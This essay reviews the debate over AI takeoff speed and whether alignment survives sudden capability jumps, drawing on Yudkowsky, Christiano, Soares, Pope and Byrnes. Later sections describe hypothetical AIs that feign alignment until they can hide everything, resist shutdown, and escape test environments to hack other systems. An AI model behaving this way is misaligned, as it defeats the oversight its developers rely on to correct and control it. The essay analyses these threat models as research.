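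But he was wrong about how AI systems would acquire that content. They learned nearly all of it through one general method, and Cyc's hand-made knowledge played almost no part. Eight researchers at Google introduced the main architecture, the transformer, in 2017. The programmer Andrej Karpathy later wrote a working version of one in about 300 lines of code, which is not far from the short page that Hanson said in 1998 nobody could write. Those 300 lines aren't enough to build a leading model, which also takes data, chips and a great deal of know-how about training runs. Hanson was right about the little insights, but he underestimated how much a simple design could do once people had supplied everything else.

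Hanson's forecasts about timing now look the weakest. He expected brain emulations to come before other human-level AI, which as late as 2019 he put a century or more away. Yudkowsky was closer on timing and on how powerful a simple, general method could be. But he was wrong to expect that a small group with the right theory could manage without the resources of the rest of the industry.

The record so far favours Hanson on leaks. Google published the transformer, and its competitors built their products on it. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published a comparable model and described how it had trained it. Yudkowsky had expected AIs to differ so much that they would have little to trade, but most developers use similar designs, so a trick that works for one usually works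 for others.

The gaps at the end of 2026 are short. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index in late October and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first in November. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best model whose weights anyone can download, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months.

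Whether three months is a small lead depends on how fast ability doubles. A three-month lead makes the leader 19% better if ability doubles once a year, and 90 times better if it doubles every two weeks. Short gaps are therefore reassuring only if progress stays near its present speed or followers speed up too.

These figures also compare only models that the public can use. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had far more powerful models that they hadn't released, and that staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use. Rivals can test a public model, copy its features and train on its answers, but they can't do this with a model used only inside the company that built it. If a company kept its strongest models internal and had them do more of its research, it would come closer to meeting the condition in Yudkowsky's reply about Engelbart, that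 a project must produce most of the progress it uses. It would still depend on the same few chip suppliers as everyone else.

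## The case for continuous takeoff and the forecasts that tested it (2017–2026)

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over the program that had beaten Lee Sedol was also evidence about how fast AI could improve. The new program used one neural network instead of the earlier version's two, and it ran on four of Google's specialised chips. Yudkowsky (2017) pointed out in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that in about two years Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far better than any human player. Human researchers had improved and simplified the design without any of the programs rewriting its own code, and he concluded that progress could look like FOOM even without self-improvement.

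He hadn't seen AlphaGo coming, and said he would have lost money betting against such fast progress. He argued that anyone who still expected slow progress would now have to assume both that the real world contains many facts that even a very fast thinker needs a long time to discover, and that AI would be slow to learn what people already know. Large language models have since undermined the second assumption, because they learn from whole libraries of text in a few months of training. The first is still plausible for subjects such as medicine, where an answer may take years of trials.

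Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero to older general tools, such as those for sorting lists and fitting lines to data. Computers had long outperformed people with these tools without coming near human-level intelligence.

It isn't clear that Go broke the trend. From 1980 to 2015, Go programs gained roughly one handicap stone of strength a year. The AlphaGo of late 2015 was four or five stones better than the best programs of 2012, and about one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. That is close to the old rate. Progress was much faster the following year. In a chart from DeepMind (2017), the version of early 2017 is rated more than 1,000 points above the one that played Lee, which implies about 300 wins for every loss. Christiano's explanation is that lone programmers had often built leading Go programs, until a large company put a team on the problem. He expected such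 jumps in areas that had received little money, and therefore not in the final approach to powerful AI, when companies would be spending all they could.

### A slow takeoff that is still fast

Christiano, then at OpenAI, set out his view in the February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and he predicted that this would happen. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one.

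World output must grow 19% a year to double in four years. In his summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gives the present doubling time as about 25 years. If a four-year doubling were followed by a two-year one and then a one-year one, output would grow eightfold in seven years, which would take 75 years at the present rate. Governments would have two years between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling.

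Even the industrial revolution was slow by this test. Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, checked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. The clear cases are thousands of years old, including one around 9000 BC, and estimates for that period are little better than guesses. The 300 years after 1300 nearly qualify, but output had fallen over the previous two centuries, so part of the growth was a recovery.

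Christiano expects a continuous takeoff mainly because people can usually build a slightly worse version of something before they can build the best one. Before anyone built an AI that could double world output in a year, one of the many companies looking for profit would already have built and deployed a somewhat weaker AI, which would be easier to make and almost as valuable. By the time the stronger AI arrived, the economy might already be growing by 50% a year. He also argued that anyone able to raise a given sum for an AI that could take over the world could have raised half as much six months earlier for one that would only transform it, and made enormous profits in between.

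He applied this to self-improvement too, arguing that AIs that are mediocre at improving AI will come before any that are great at it. If a system could go from human level to far beyond it in a day, an earlier system could have done so in a month, and the earlier one would have got there first. In 2021 he sketched what might follow once AI had doubled the overall speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, the one after that three, and so on. Those intervals add up to a year, so Christiano's path also ends in something that many people would call a FOOM. But he denied that AI could get there without first spending some time contributing about as much as the human researchers.

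The argument holds only if the weaker AI is nearly as useful as the stronger one, and if people notice this and are free to act on it. Christiano wasn't certain of either condition, and according to Alexander, he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### Why humans and chimpanzees might be a bad guide

Christiano considered the comparison between chimpanzees and humans the best argument for a fast takeoff. In Alexander's account, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, with unremarkable results, then roughly quadrupled again from chimpanzees to humans, who took over the planet. If AI follows the same course, a developer could see modest gains from several large models and then get something completely different from the next.

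Christiano answered that evolution selected for having surviving offspring, not for producing science or technology. A chimpanzee slightly better at accumulating knowledge would have gained little from it, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at technology could go unused for millions of years. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has no sales department. When it opens one, sales shoot up, though the products are the same. AI developers want useful systems and look for such changes all the time, so they should find them early, while the systems are still weak.

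The essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate* splits this answer into two claims. The first, that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for cultural ability all along, is hard to test. The second, that AI developers will keep selecting for whatever makes their systems more capable, is only partly true, because developers improve what they can measure and what they think of trying.

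In 2024, for example, OpenAI reported that its general model GPT-4o solved an average of 12% of the problems on a difficult American school mathematics exam, while its reasoning model o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each problem. This large gain came from a new training method, which companies had not found earlier even though it was one of the most profitable things they could have looked for. Competitors copied the method within months, as Christiano would have expected.

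Yudkowsky replied that evolution wasn't selecting for nuclear engineering in humans either. It selected people for chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same brains turned out to be able to build a reactor. So a fairly small change to a chimpanzee-like mind can open up a huge range of tasks at once, whatever was being selected for. This is evidence that such changes exist, but we can infer much less from it about whether AI developers will come across one suddenly or first find many weaker versions they can sell.

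Using the comparison to estimate the speed of takeoff goes wrong in a different way. Alexander notes that seven million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, out of about 500 million years of animal evolution. The same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. The same arithmetic shrinks the 10,000 years from the first farms to the first computers to half a day. Alexander calls the conversion forced, and it is, because nothing connects the rate of genetic change to the pace of AI research.

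### How often does technology jump?

Both men drew on the history of technology. Yudkowsky cited atomic bombs and the Wright brothers, while Christiano cited ships, computers and chess programs. AI Impacts, a group led by the researcher Katja Grace, tried to count historical cases instead of picking favourites.

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity in years of past progress. Suppose the world's longest bridge has been getting 10 metres longer each year, and then one year a new bridge beats the record by 510 metres. That is 51 years of progress in one year, so the discontinuity is 50 years. The result depends on how the researchers extend the old trend. Some records rise by a steady amount and others by a steady percentage, and the researchers used their judgement about which to assume.

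The researchers examined 38 trends, such as the size of ships, the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. They judged that ten events had produced a robust discontinuity equal to at least a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate. The ten did not include AlexNet, an image-recognition network whose success in 2012 many people describe as a breakthrough.

The ten are a varied group. The Paris Gun of 1918 sent shells about six times as high as anything people had launched before, but it did little for the German war effort. Engineers can often achieve a spectacular result on one measure by giving up everything else that makes a machine useful. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how a threshold can create a jump. Aircraft had been improving steadily for years, but they couldn't improve the record for crossing the ocean until one had the range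 to do it, and that one was much faster than any ship. Atomic bombs represented thousands of years of progress in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

The count doesn't come from a fair sample, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to correct for this and estimated that about 24% of technologies have had a large discontinuity. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued for a lower figure for AI, perhaps 5%. People had a reason to expect a jump from atomic bombs before the first test, because the bombs used entirely new physics, but he saw no equally specific reason to expect one from AI.

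Even 24% is compatible with AI Impacts' judgement that the base rate is extremely low. If a technology jumps once in a hundred years, the chance of a jump in any particular year is 1%. A takeoff forecast depends on the chance of a jump during the few years around human-level AI, which is much closer to the chance in a single year than to the chance over a technology's whole history.

A more serious problem is that the study measures jumps in years of progress. AI research began in the 1950s, so a hundred-year jump would exceed all the progress the field has ever made. A five-year jump wouldn't count as large in the study, yet five years of recent progress separate a program that could barely finish a short function from agents that do a day's work for a skilled programmer. If a jump of that size came overnight at the level of the best human researchers, few people would call the takeoff continuous.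 The study gives some reason to doubt jumps of a century, but little reason to rule out the smaller ones that would matter here.

### Smooth trends and hidden thresholds

In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this in an online chat, after Yudkowsky had gone through *Takeoff speeds* section by section. Yudkowsky accepted that every powerful AI would have weaker predecessors but denied that they would have to matter much.

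Alexander illustrates the idea with an AI whose IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a minor paper, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society. The growth rate is the same both times, so a historian with the right graph could later call the whole process gradual.

Yudkowsky gave similar real examples. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aircraft, but none of them flew at a fifth of its speed. Nobody had released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He expected thresholds in an AI's situation as well as in its abilities. If an AI could hide only 95% of what it was doing, its operators would catch it, so it would have a reason to wait to act until it could hide everything. A small improvement in concealment could therefore cause a very large change in behaviour.

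Christiano replied that projects at the front of a crowded field have already taken the easy gains, so a single idea rarely brings a huge improvement there, though it often does for teams that are catching up. He also expected that if a strange prototype could come out of nowhere and end the world, products worth $100 billion a year would come out of nowhere too, and none had. Yudkowsky thought important inventions often came from the edge of a big field. The first nuclear reactor, for example, took a tiny share of military research spending. He thought a laboratory might similarly put $1 billion into the decisive method before anyone else had put in $100 million.

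OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on a scale that nobody else had tried, and it took about a year for others to announce models of similar size. By 2026 all the large developers were spending billions on the same approach. Scaling up language models had gone from a somewhat neglected method to the crowded field that Christiano described, although there could still be a neglected method somewhere else.

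They also disagreed about whether the feedback loop has a threshold. Yudkowsky objected that a nuclear pile with a multiplication factor of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a factor of 1.001, so a mediocre self-improver need not resemble a great one. The two piles do end up very different, but the difference is hard to see at first. At 1.001, a quantity takes 693 rounds to double, which would be 13 years if a round of AI improvement lasted a week. A sudden takeoff needs the factor to rise well above 1, or the rounds to be very short, and Christiano could reasonably ask why either should happen without anyone noticing the stages in between.

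Yudkowsky considered world output a poor measure because he thought regulation would keep AI's economic effects small until the end. He said companies could already design a vaccine in a day but then needed years to get permission to sell it. The first company with a world-ending AI might also be able to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before the car could be approved. In his main scenario, economic growth stays at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies.

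This made it very hard for them to find a bet. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky kept taking credit for surprises such as AlphaGo without predicting any in advance. Yudkowsky's confident claims were about what happens after AI passes the threshold, when he expected nobody to be alive to settle a bet. He later listed events that he considered more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and a developer spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano didn't expect either before the period of greatest danger. In a later conversation, Yudkowsky cited EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play, as straightforward evidence against Christiano's view of current AI.

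Some of Christiano's offhand predictions are now easy to check. He thought Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, would soon earn less than $10 million a year and then double its revenue annually. Doubling from $10 million in 2022 gives $160 million in 2026. In December 2025 Anthropic said that its programming tool, Claude Code, had passed $1 billion a year in revenue six months after its full release. Programming tools did become useful by degrees, as he predicted, but far faster. He also thought competitors would cut into the chip designer Nvidia's profits and its shares would fall behind those of other AI companies. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. Its large lead in a crowded and very profitable field lasted much longer than he expected.

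### The olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one concrete disagreement, over whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for secondary-school students, who have nine hours over two days to solve six problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano recorded his own forecast as less than 8% and Yudkowsky's as more than 16%. The forecasting site Metaculus had put the chance at about 8%, with a median date of 2039.

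In 2024, systems from Google DeepMind scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold, though they needed up to three days for a single problem. In July 2025, a model from DeepMind and one from OpenAI each scored 35 within the contest's time limits, enough for gold, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost.

He had also put the chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years at less than 4%. To avoid arguments later, he had fixed a rule for choosing that problem. It would usually be problem 6, but it would be problem 3 if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In 2024 DeepMind's system solved problem 6, which only five contestants had managed. But problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra that year, so the hardest problem under the rule was problem 3, which the system couldn't solve. In 2025 it was problem 6, and both gold-winning models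 failed on it, so the forecast held in both years.

Yudkowsky had given the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so by Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Yudkowsky's view by two to one. If no AI had won gold, that person should have favoured Christiano's view by 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to one. Christiano had written beforehand that a gold might raise his own probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, a shift similar in size to the two-to-one update.

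Two to one probably overstates what the result shows about takeoff. Neither man had thought about the question for more than a few hours, and both considered a gold unlikely. They were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. Christiano pointed out that there was almost no earlier trend to extend and that companies had invested little in the area, so his theory of crowded fields gave no definite prediction. The forecasts measured how soon each expected strong mathematical AI more than how abruptly they expected it to arrive. Someone who expected fast but perfectly smooth progress would also have predicted the gold, and the progress from silver to gold in a year was fairly smooth.

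### What happened to ability and to output

Nearly everyone else was also too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Professional-level forecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, by a small margin. When Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2% of it. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would solve 32% by the end of 2026, but they had reached 94% by September.

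Progress this fast can still be continuous, and on broad measures it mostly has been. The evaluation group METR reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the length of software tasks leading systems could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, measures how often AI completes paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that two leading models scored about 21% and its new Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

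AI has passed through the human range on some tasks faster than Christiano expected. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026), Ben Wilson compares professional forecasters with the best forecasting bots on the same questions. The human team led by 0.26 points per question in summer 2026, a statistical tie. The gap had been similarly small that spring, but it was 20 points a year before that.

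Progress in mathematics looks the most like a sudden break. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong post from December 2026, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. AI Impacts' measure would make this a discontinuity of more than 33 years, spread over half a year. Contest results and benchmark scores rose rapidly but steadily over the same period. The number of famous problems solved stayed near its old level until AI was strong enough to solve them, then rose sharply. Yudkowsky was right that a smooth rise in ability can have sudden results. But the mathematical systems had many useful and widely sold predecessors, and several companies reached this level at nearly the same time, so the advance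 didn't come from a strange prototype at the edge of the field.

So far, none of this has had much effect on the size of the economy. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, and he called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Christiano's four-year doubling would need growth of 19% a year, and the world economy is growing at about 3%.

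A short timeline could therefore make takeoff fast by Christiano's definition even if AI abilities keep rising smoothly. In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had earlier expected a longer wait, forecast that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030. If he is right and the economy then takes off quickly, there may be no time for a four-year doubling of output first. The researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave plenty of time for one.

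### Would institutions set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly and call the technology transformative. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended work where a good result is hard to define.

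There is decent evidence for the chasm. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although the same generation of models was proving famous theorems.

In medicine, institutions can slow a capable system down. *Becker's Hospital Review* described a pilot that began in Utah in October 2026 and lets an AI write new prescriptions for acne, but only from a short list of creams and similar treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400. Even a much better model would have to wait for those 500 patients.

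In 2021, Yudkowsky had drawn the opposite conclusion from nearly the same observation. He reasoned that if institutions hold back every ordinary use of AI, the world gets little warning before a system arrives that is strong enough to ignore them. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan think the same friction gives society time to adapt, and they want to use that time to reform institutions and make society more resilient.

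The disagreement is over how much an AI can do without anyone's permission. A drug needs trials and a regulator's approval, and a factory needs land, workers and a power supply. A proof needs only a computer, which is one reason mathematics changed so quickly. A company can use a new model in its own research on the day the model finishes training. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems without permission. Slow institutions are a good reason to expect gradual change in hospitals and building sites, but they offer much less protection against an AI that its developers can't contain.

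## Would alignment survive a sudden jump in ability? (2021–2026)

If an AI's aims match what people want, a failure to contain it need not be a disaster. Developers therefore try to train good aims into their systems, and they check the results on systems too weak to do irreparable harm. The main reason to fear a sudden jump in ability is that those checks might not apply to the more capable system it produces.

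### One critical try

Yudkowsky made this argument in June 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do roughly whatever people can. His institute, MIRI, later published an edited version. He set a low bar for success. An AI that carried out one enormous, useful task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people would satisfy him. He also thought that people could solve the problem if they had a hundred years and as many retries as they liked. He argued that they won't have the retries:

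1. Developers can safely train and test an AI only while it is too weak to kill everyone if its aims turn out to be wrong.
2. Sooner or later, someone will run an AI that is strong enough to do so. If the leading developer holds back, others will catch up within a few years.
3. That AI will have options that no weaker system had, such as a real chance of escaping human control for good.
4. So the methods that made weaker systems behave well must now work in conditions where nobody has tested them.
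5. If they fail, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

None of this requires a sudden jump. If AI took thirty years to go from harmless to dangerous, there would still be a first system that could take over, and nobody would have tested a system in that position before. But speed affects how much earlier tests would help. The last safe test is good evidence about the next system if that system is only 5% more able, but hardly any evidence if it is a thousand times more able. Yudkowsky also expected fast gains in ability to make many alignment problems appear at about the same time, and this part of his case does depend on a sudden jump.

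Gradual progress helps with some faults more than others. Similarly, a bank that lets a new clerk handle a little more money each month will discover carelessness or greed while its losses are small. But even ten years of clean accounts are weak evidence of honesty, because a patient clerk could be waiting to steal until there is enough money to disappear with.

Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to resemble the patient clerk. He considered an AI that acts aligned to fool its developers, and supposed that this problem appears after about half of the other alignment problems. The remaining half would then first appear in systems that might already be hiding things.

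Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepted that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, and that AIs might take power in an abrupt coup. But he argued that developers can learn from experiments and failures before that. For example, they can study deception in weaker systems. Later problems matter only if they solve deception, and they can then study those problems too. He also thought developers don't need to make a single leap from safe conditions to dangerous ones, because they can keep training a system as its ability rises.

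He conceded that companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to act on what they could learn from the weaker systems. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions, but not much harder scientifically.

The record since 2022 mostly fits Christiano's picture. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a post that revisits Yudkowsky's list, points out that developers' methods only have to carry over from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and then to GPT-5.5, rather than all the way from GPT-3 to GPT-5.4. No sharp gain in ability had yet broken this pattern, although AI was already doing a lot of AI research. A commenter replied that even these small steps had caused problems, such as OpenAI's o3 model often lying, and that people still supervised most of the research.

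So developers have been able to repair faults they noticed between one model and the next, which is good evidence about small steps in ability but very little about a large one. Another commenter reported that Christiano now gives a slow takeoff only a 40% chance. His definition concerns economic output, so he may still expect AI to improve smoothly, but a faster takeoff would leave less time to learn from each failure.

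### The sharp left turn

Untested methods sometimes work, so the argument also needs a reason to expect these to fail. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, offered one in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He predicted that some team's AI would at some point start to work well far outside its training and master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, without specific practice in its most impressive feats. Its abilities would carry over to the new fields, but its good behaviour would not. Soares called this the "sharp left turn".

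He imagined a company called OpenMind that trains its AIs in video games and simulations. They pursue goals that the staff describe in English, let certain characters remove them from the game, avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and answer moral questions well, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system's abilities extend far beyond the games. It still avoids assuming that bad outcomes are unlikely, a habit it learned in training that helps with almost any goal. But it stops accepting shutdown, as it had also learned to do, because being shut down would get in the way of almost any goal.

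The story depends on a difference between beliefs and goals. Training on many tasks rewards the same general skills, and a mind with false beliefs is corrected when its predictions fail. If an engineer miscalculates a load, the bridge can collapse, whatever it was built for. Nothing similar corrects an AI whose goal fits every training example but differs from what its developers meant. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes reality as "hitting back" against false predictions but not against such goals. This goes further than the orthogonality thesis, which is only that high intelligence and bad goals can go together.

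Soares wasn't talking about recursive self-improvement. He noted that people left the other animals far behind without being able to rewrite their own brains. The Alignment Forum's *Sharp Left Turn* entry defines the term without mentioning speed. A sharp left turn could therefore happen without a FOOM. It could also take a year instead of a weekend, though people would then have more chance to notice it.

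The prediction is hard to test before the event. Soares said in advance that language models' good answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him, because he expected weaker AIs to keep improving on such measures. So far they have kept improving. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) describes more capable models as more aligned on several measures, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. Soares said a better theory of intelligence could change his mind, as could AI passing some threshold of ability without a left turn, but he couldn't say which threshold.

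He was right that this sort of improvement is weak evidence, since both sides expected it. But if steadily worse behaviour would have made his view more likely, steadily better behaviour must make it at least slightly less likely.

### Does evolution show that values break?

Yudkowsky and Soares both argued from human evolution, the one case in which an optimizing process has produced general intelligence. Natural selection favoured whatever left more copies of a creature's genes. It gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well on the savannah. But when people became able to understand genes, they didn't start to care about spreading them. They invented condoms and ice cream, which satisfy those desires without helping to spread genes. Yudkowsky stressed that human behaviour diverged from what selection favoured quickly, and long after humans had become generally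 intelligent. An observer who had watched them for tens of thousands of years would have seen little sign of it.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope disputed the comparison. He first argued that humans leapt ahead in ability because culture let them pass on what they learned, which in most animals is lost at death. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a twenty-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if human culture saves only one part in 10,000 of that learning, it still gathers information about 100,000 times faster than evolution does.

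AI developers don't throw away anything comparable. They use most of their computing power on a few big training runs, and OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope concluded that a future AI would have no untapped billionfold resource to draw on.

His separate objection about values is that modern people have new brains, which grew up with ice cream and contraception and learned from different rewards than ancient hunters' brains did. Pope compared this to training the same kind of system twice on different data, whereas the sharp left turn concerns a single system that meets new conditions after training. Evolution also never built the idea of genes into the brain's rewards and couldn't step in when people learned the wrong thing, but developers can train directly on examples of what they want and can intervene.

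Quintin Pope compared evolution to a car company whose cars explode because "insane space clowns" had fitted landmines as hubcaps, so other carmakers would have nothing to learn from it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023) that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, since the details always differ. A commenter on the *Response* defended the example as a case where two situations look alike but have entirely different causes.

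Pope's rule is sensible if he has found the right cause, which isn't certain. Young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their elders, so humans weren't the first animals to pass on what they learned, though they were the first to build a science on it.

Steven Byrnes, who researches how AI might come to work like the brain, took up this gap in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). He agreed that evolution is a poor model of AI training. But he thought open-ended progress needs people to come up with ideas, pick out the good ones and keep building on them, and that Pope had explained only how ideas spread. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will learn more mathematics without any new data. Byrnes thought the publicly available AI models of the time could hardly do this without human help.

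He replaced evolution with a fictional designer called Ev. A hundred thousand years ago, Ev designs the human brain, with traits such as a taste for sugar and a dislike of pain, and tests it in Africa. She wants people to pass on their genes, and they do. She comes back in 2025 to find video games, birth control pills and drugs that suppress the hunger she built in. The brains are the same, but people have created new conditions by working things out. An AI that could do the same would keep putting itself into situations its designers had never considered.

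It isn't clear that Ev should be unhappy. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and the writer Jacob Cannell have argued that humans turned out rather well by evolution's standard, since there are billions of them and most still want children. Byrnes replied that what matters is how surprised Ev would be. But surprises aren't always disasters, and this example can't show how often they would be.

Ev also stayed away for the whole 100,000 years. In his 2022 reply to Yudkowsky, Christiano preferred to compare AI training with animal breeding, because breeders choose the traits they want. He thought people bred to be friendly and to accept correction would probably stay that way across the present range of human ability. If the cleverest of the friendly ones ran the breeding programme, it might break down only far beyond that range. Breeding is closer to what AI companies do, but breeders can select only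 for behaviour they see, so the comparison doesn't help much with the patient clerk.

Another argument is that alignment should carry over better than ability. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone with no idea how to make a deadly virus can still object to one, so an AI could learn that objection long before it could make the virus. Byrnes accepts this for AIs that consult people at every step but doubts it for AIs that work alone for long periods, because the way they see a situation may change as they learn more about it.

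Pope's best evidence comes from AI research rather than evolution. He listed eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in AI ability, and expected almost every pairing of the two to work after ordinary engineering. For example, developers can still use people's ratings of a model's answers to train it after they change its size or design. The main exception was interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, which researchers may have to redo when the design changes. He suggested picking a method and an advance at random and measuring whether one interferes with the other.

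He still thought a fast takeoff was possible if AIs did AI research or gathered their own training data. He considered the second riskier, since a model gets its values mostly from its data. His proposed experiment would give better evidence than any analogy to apes, but it can cover only advances that people have already made.

### One powerful idea

Another criticism is about how Yudkowsky reasons. In a long online chat with him in late 2021, Richard Ngo, who worked on AI at OpenAI, thought that Yudkowsky's early writing on self-improvement had relied too heavily on one very powerful abstraction and neglected how messy such abstractions become in the real world. He suspected that Yudkowsky was making the same mistake with consequentialism, the idea that a capable mind chooses its actions based on their consequences. The case for a break in alignment depends heavily on this idea, because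 a mind that plans well towards almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown.

Yudkowsky admitted that deep learning had produced powerful AI without self-improvement. But he said he had always meant self-improvement to explain what would happen after AI reached human level, not how it would get there. He still thought that argument was correct and that a sufficiently smart AI would FOOM if people lost control of it, though in his view the argument didn't address what was driving events at the time.

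Ngo answered that a forecast also assumes that nothing else will make its central idea less relevant, and that if this assumption is false, the forecast is wrong even if the rest is sound. Yudkowsky accepted this and agreed that another surprise might come before AGI, but he thought that counting on a helpful one was like expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matched.

Ngo also asked whether successful predictions in economics supported the utility theory behind this argument. Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence. Apollo shows what careful planning towards a distant target can achieve. But the planners were thousands of people with families, hobbies and mixed motives, so it isn't much evidence that a mind able to reach the Moon will sacrifice everything else to one goal.

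The criticism is a reason to doubt near-certain predictions that alignment would fail in a sudden jump, especially when they come from someone whose previous central idea turned out to matter less, or later, than he expected. It doesn't show that alignment would survive.

### A surprise in the other direction

Byrnes expects another surprise before AGI, and expects it to be bad. In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), he predicts that language models will never become superintelligent and that someone will instead discover a different kind of learning algorithm, similar to the one in the human brain. He offers the brain as proof that such an algorithm exists, since people invented farming, science and computers with the same unmodified brain design.

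He guesses that a human-level system of this kind would need about one gaming graphics card, even for training. Once the new method did anything impressive, he thinks it would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. Thirty person-years is a month's work for 360 people. Takeoff would then be sharp and local with or without self-improvement, so he uses "foom" more loosely than most people do. He thinks AGI is probably 5 to 25 years away.

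Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that evidence from language models wouldn't carry over to brain-like AI. Language models learn mainly by imitating human text, and when people in that text are kind, they are rarely hiding a plan to betray someone. So he thinks the niceness of current models is mostly real, particularly in models from before 2025. A brain-like AI would imitate people only if it had a reason to. If it saw a man queue for ice cream, it would learn how to get ice cream, but that wouldn't make it care about him. Its desires would come from a reward function that programmers write, and nobody knows how to write one that produces kindness.

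To show how much of language models' ability comes from imitation, he gives a partly invented example of a model attempting a hard proof. Its chance of success is 1 in 10⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after it learns from human text, 1% after training on ratings of its answers, and 30% after training on problems with answers that a computer can check. Learning from human text accounts for 156 of the 164 doublings in the chance of success, or 95%, a little below the 99% that Byrnes gives. He expects this share to fall as companies do more training on problems with checkable answers, and he says language models would then become more dangerous too.

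The distinction between imitation and reward is useful even if his forecast is wrong, and the forecast has several weak points. A simple central idea can still take a long time to develop. A short guide could explain the basic design of a language model, yet building one that people wanted to use took years of work and vast amounts of computing power. Developers could also train a brain-like system to imitate human text before they rewarded it for anything, since most learning methods allow some mixture of imitation and reward.

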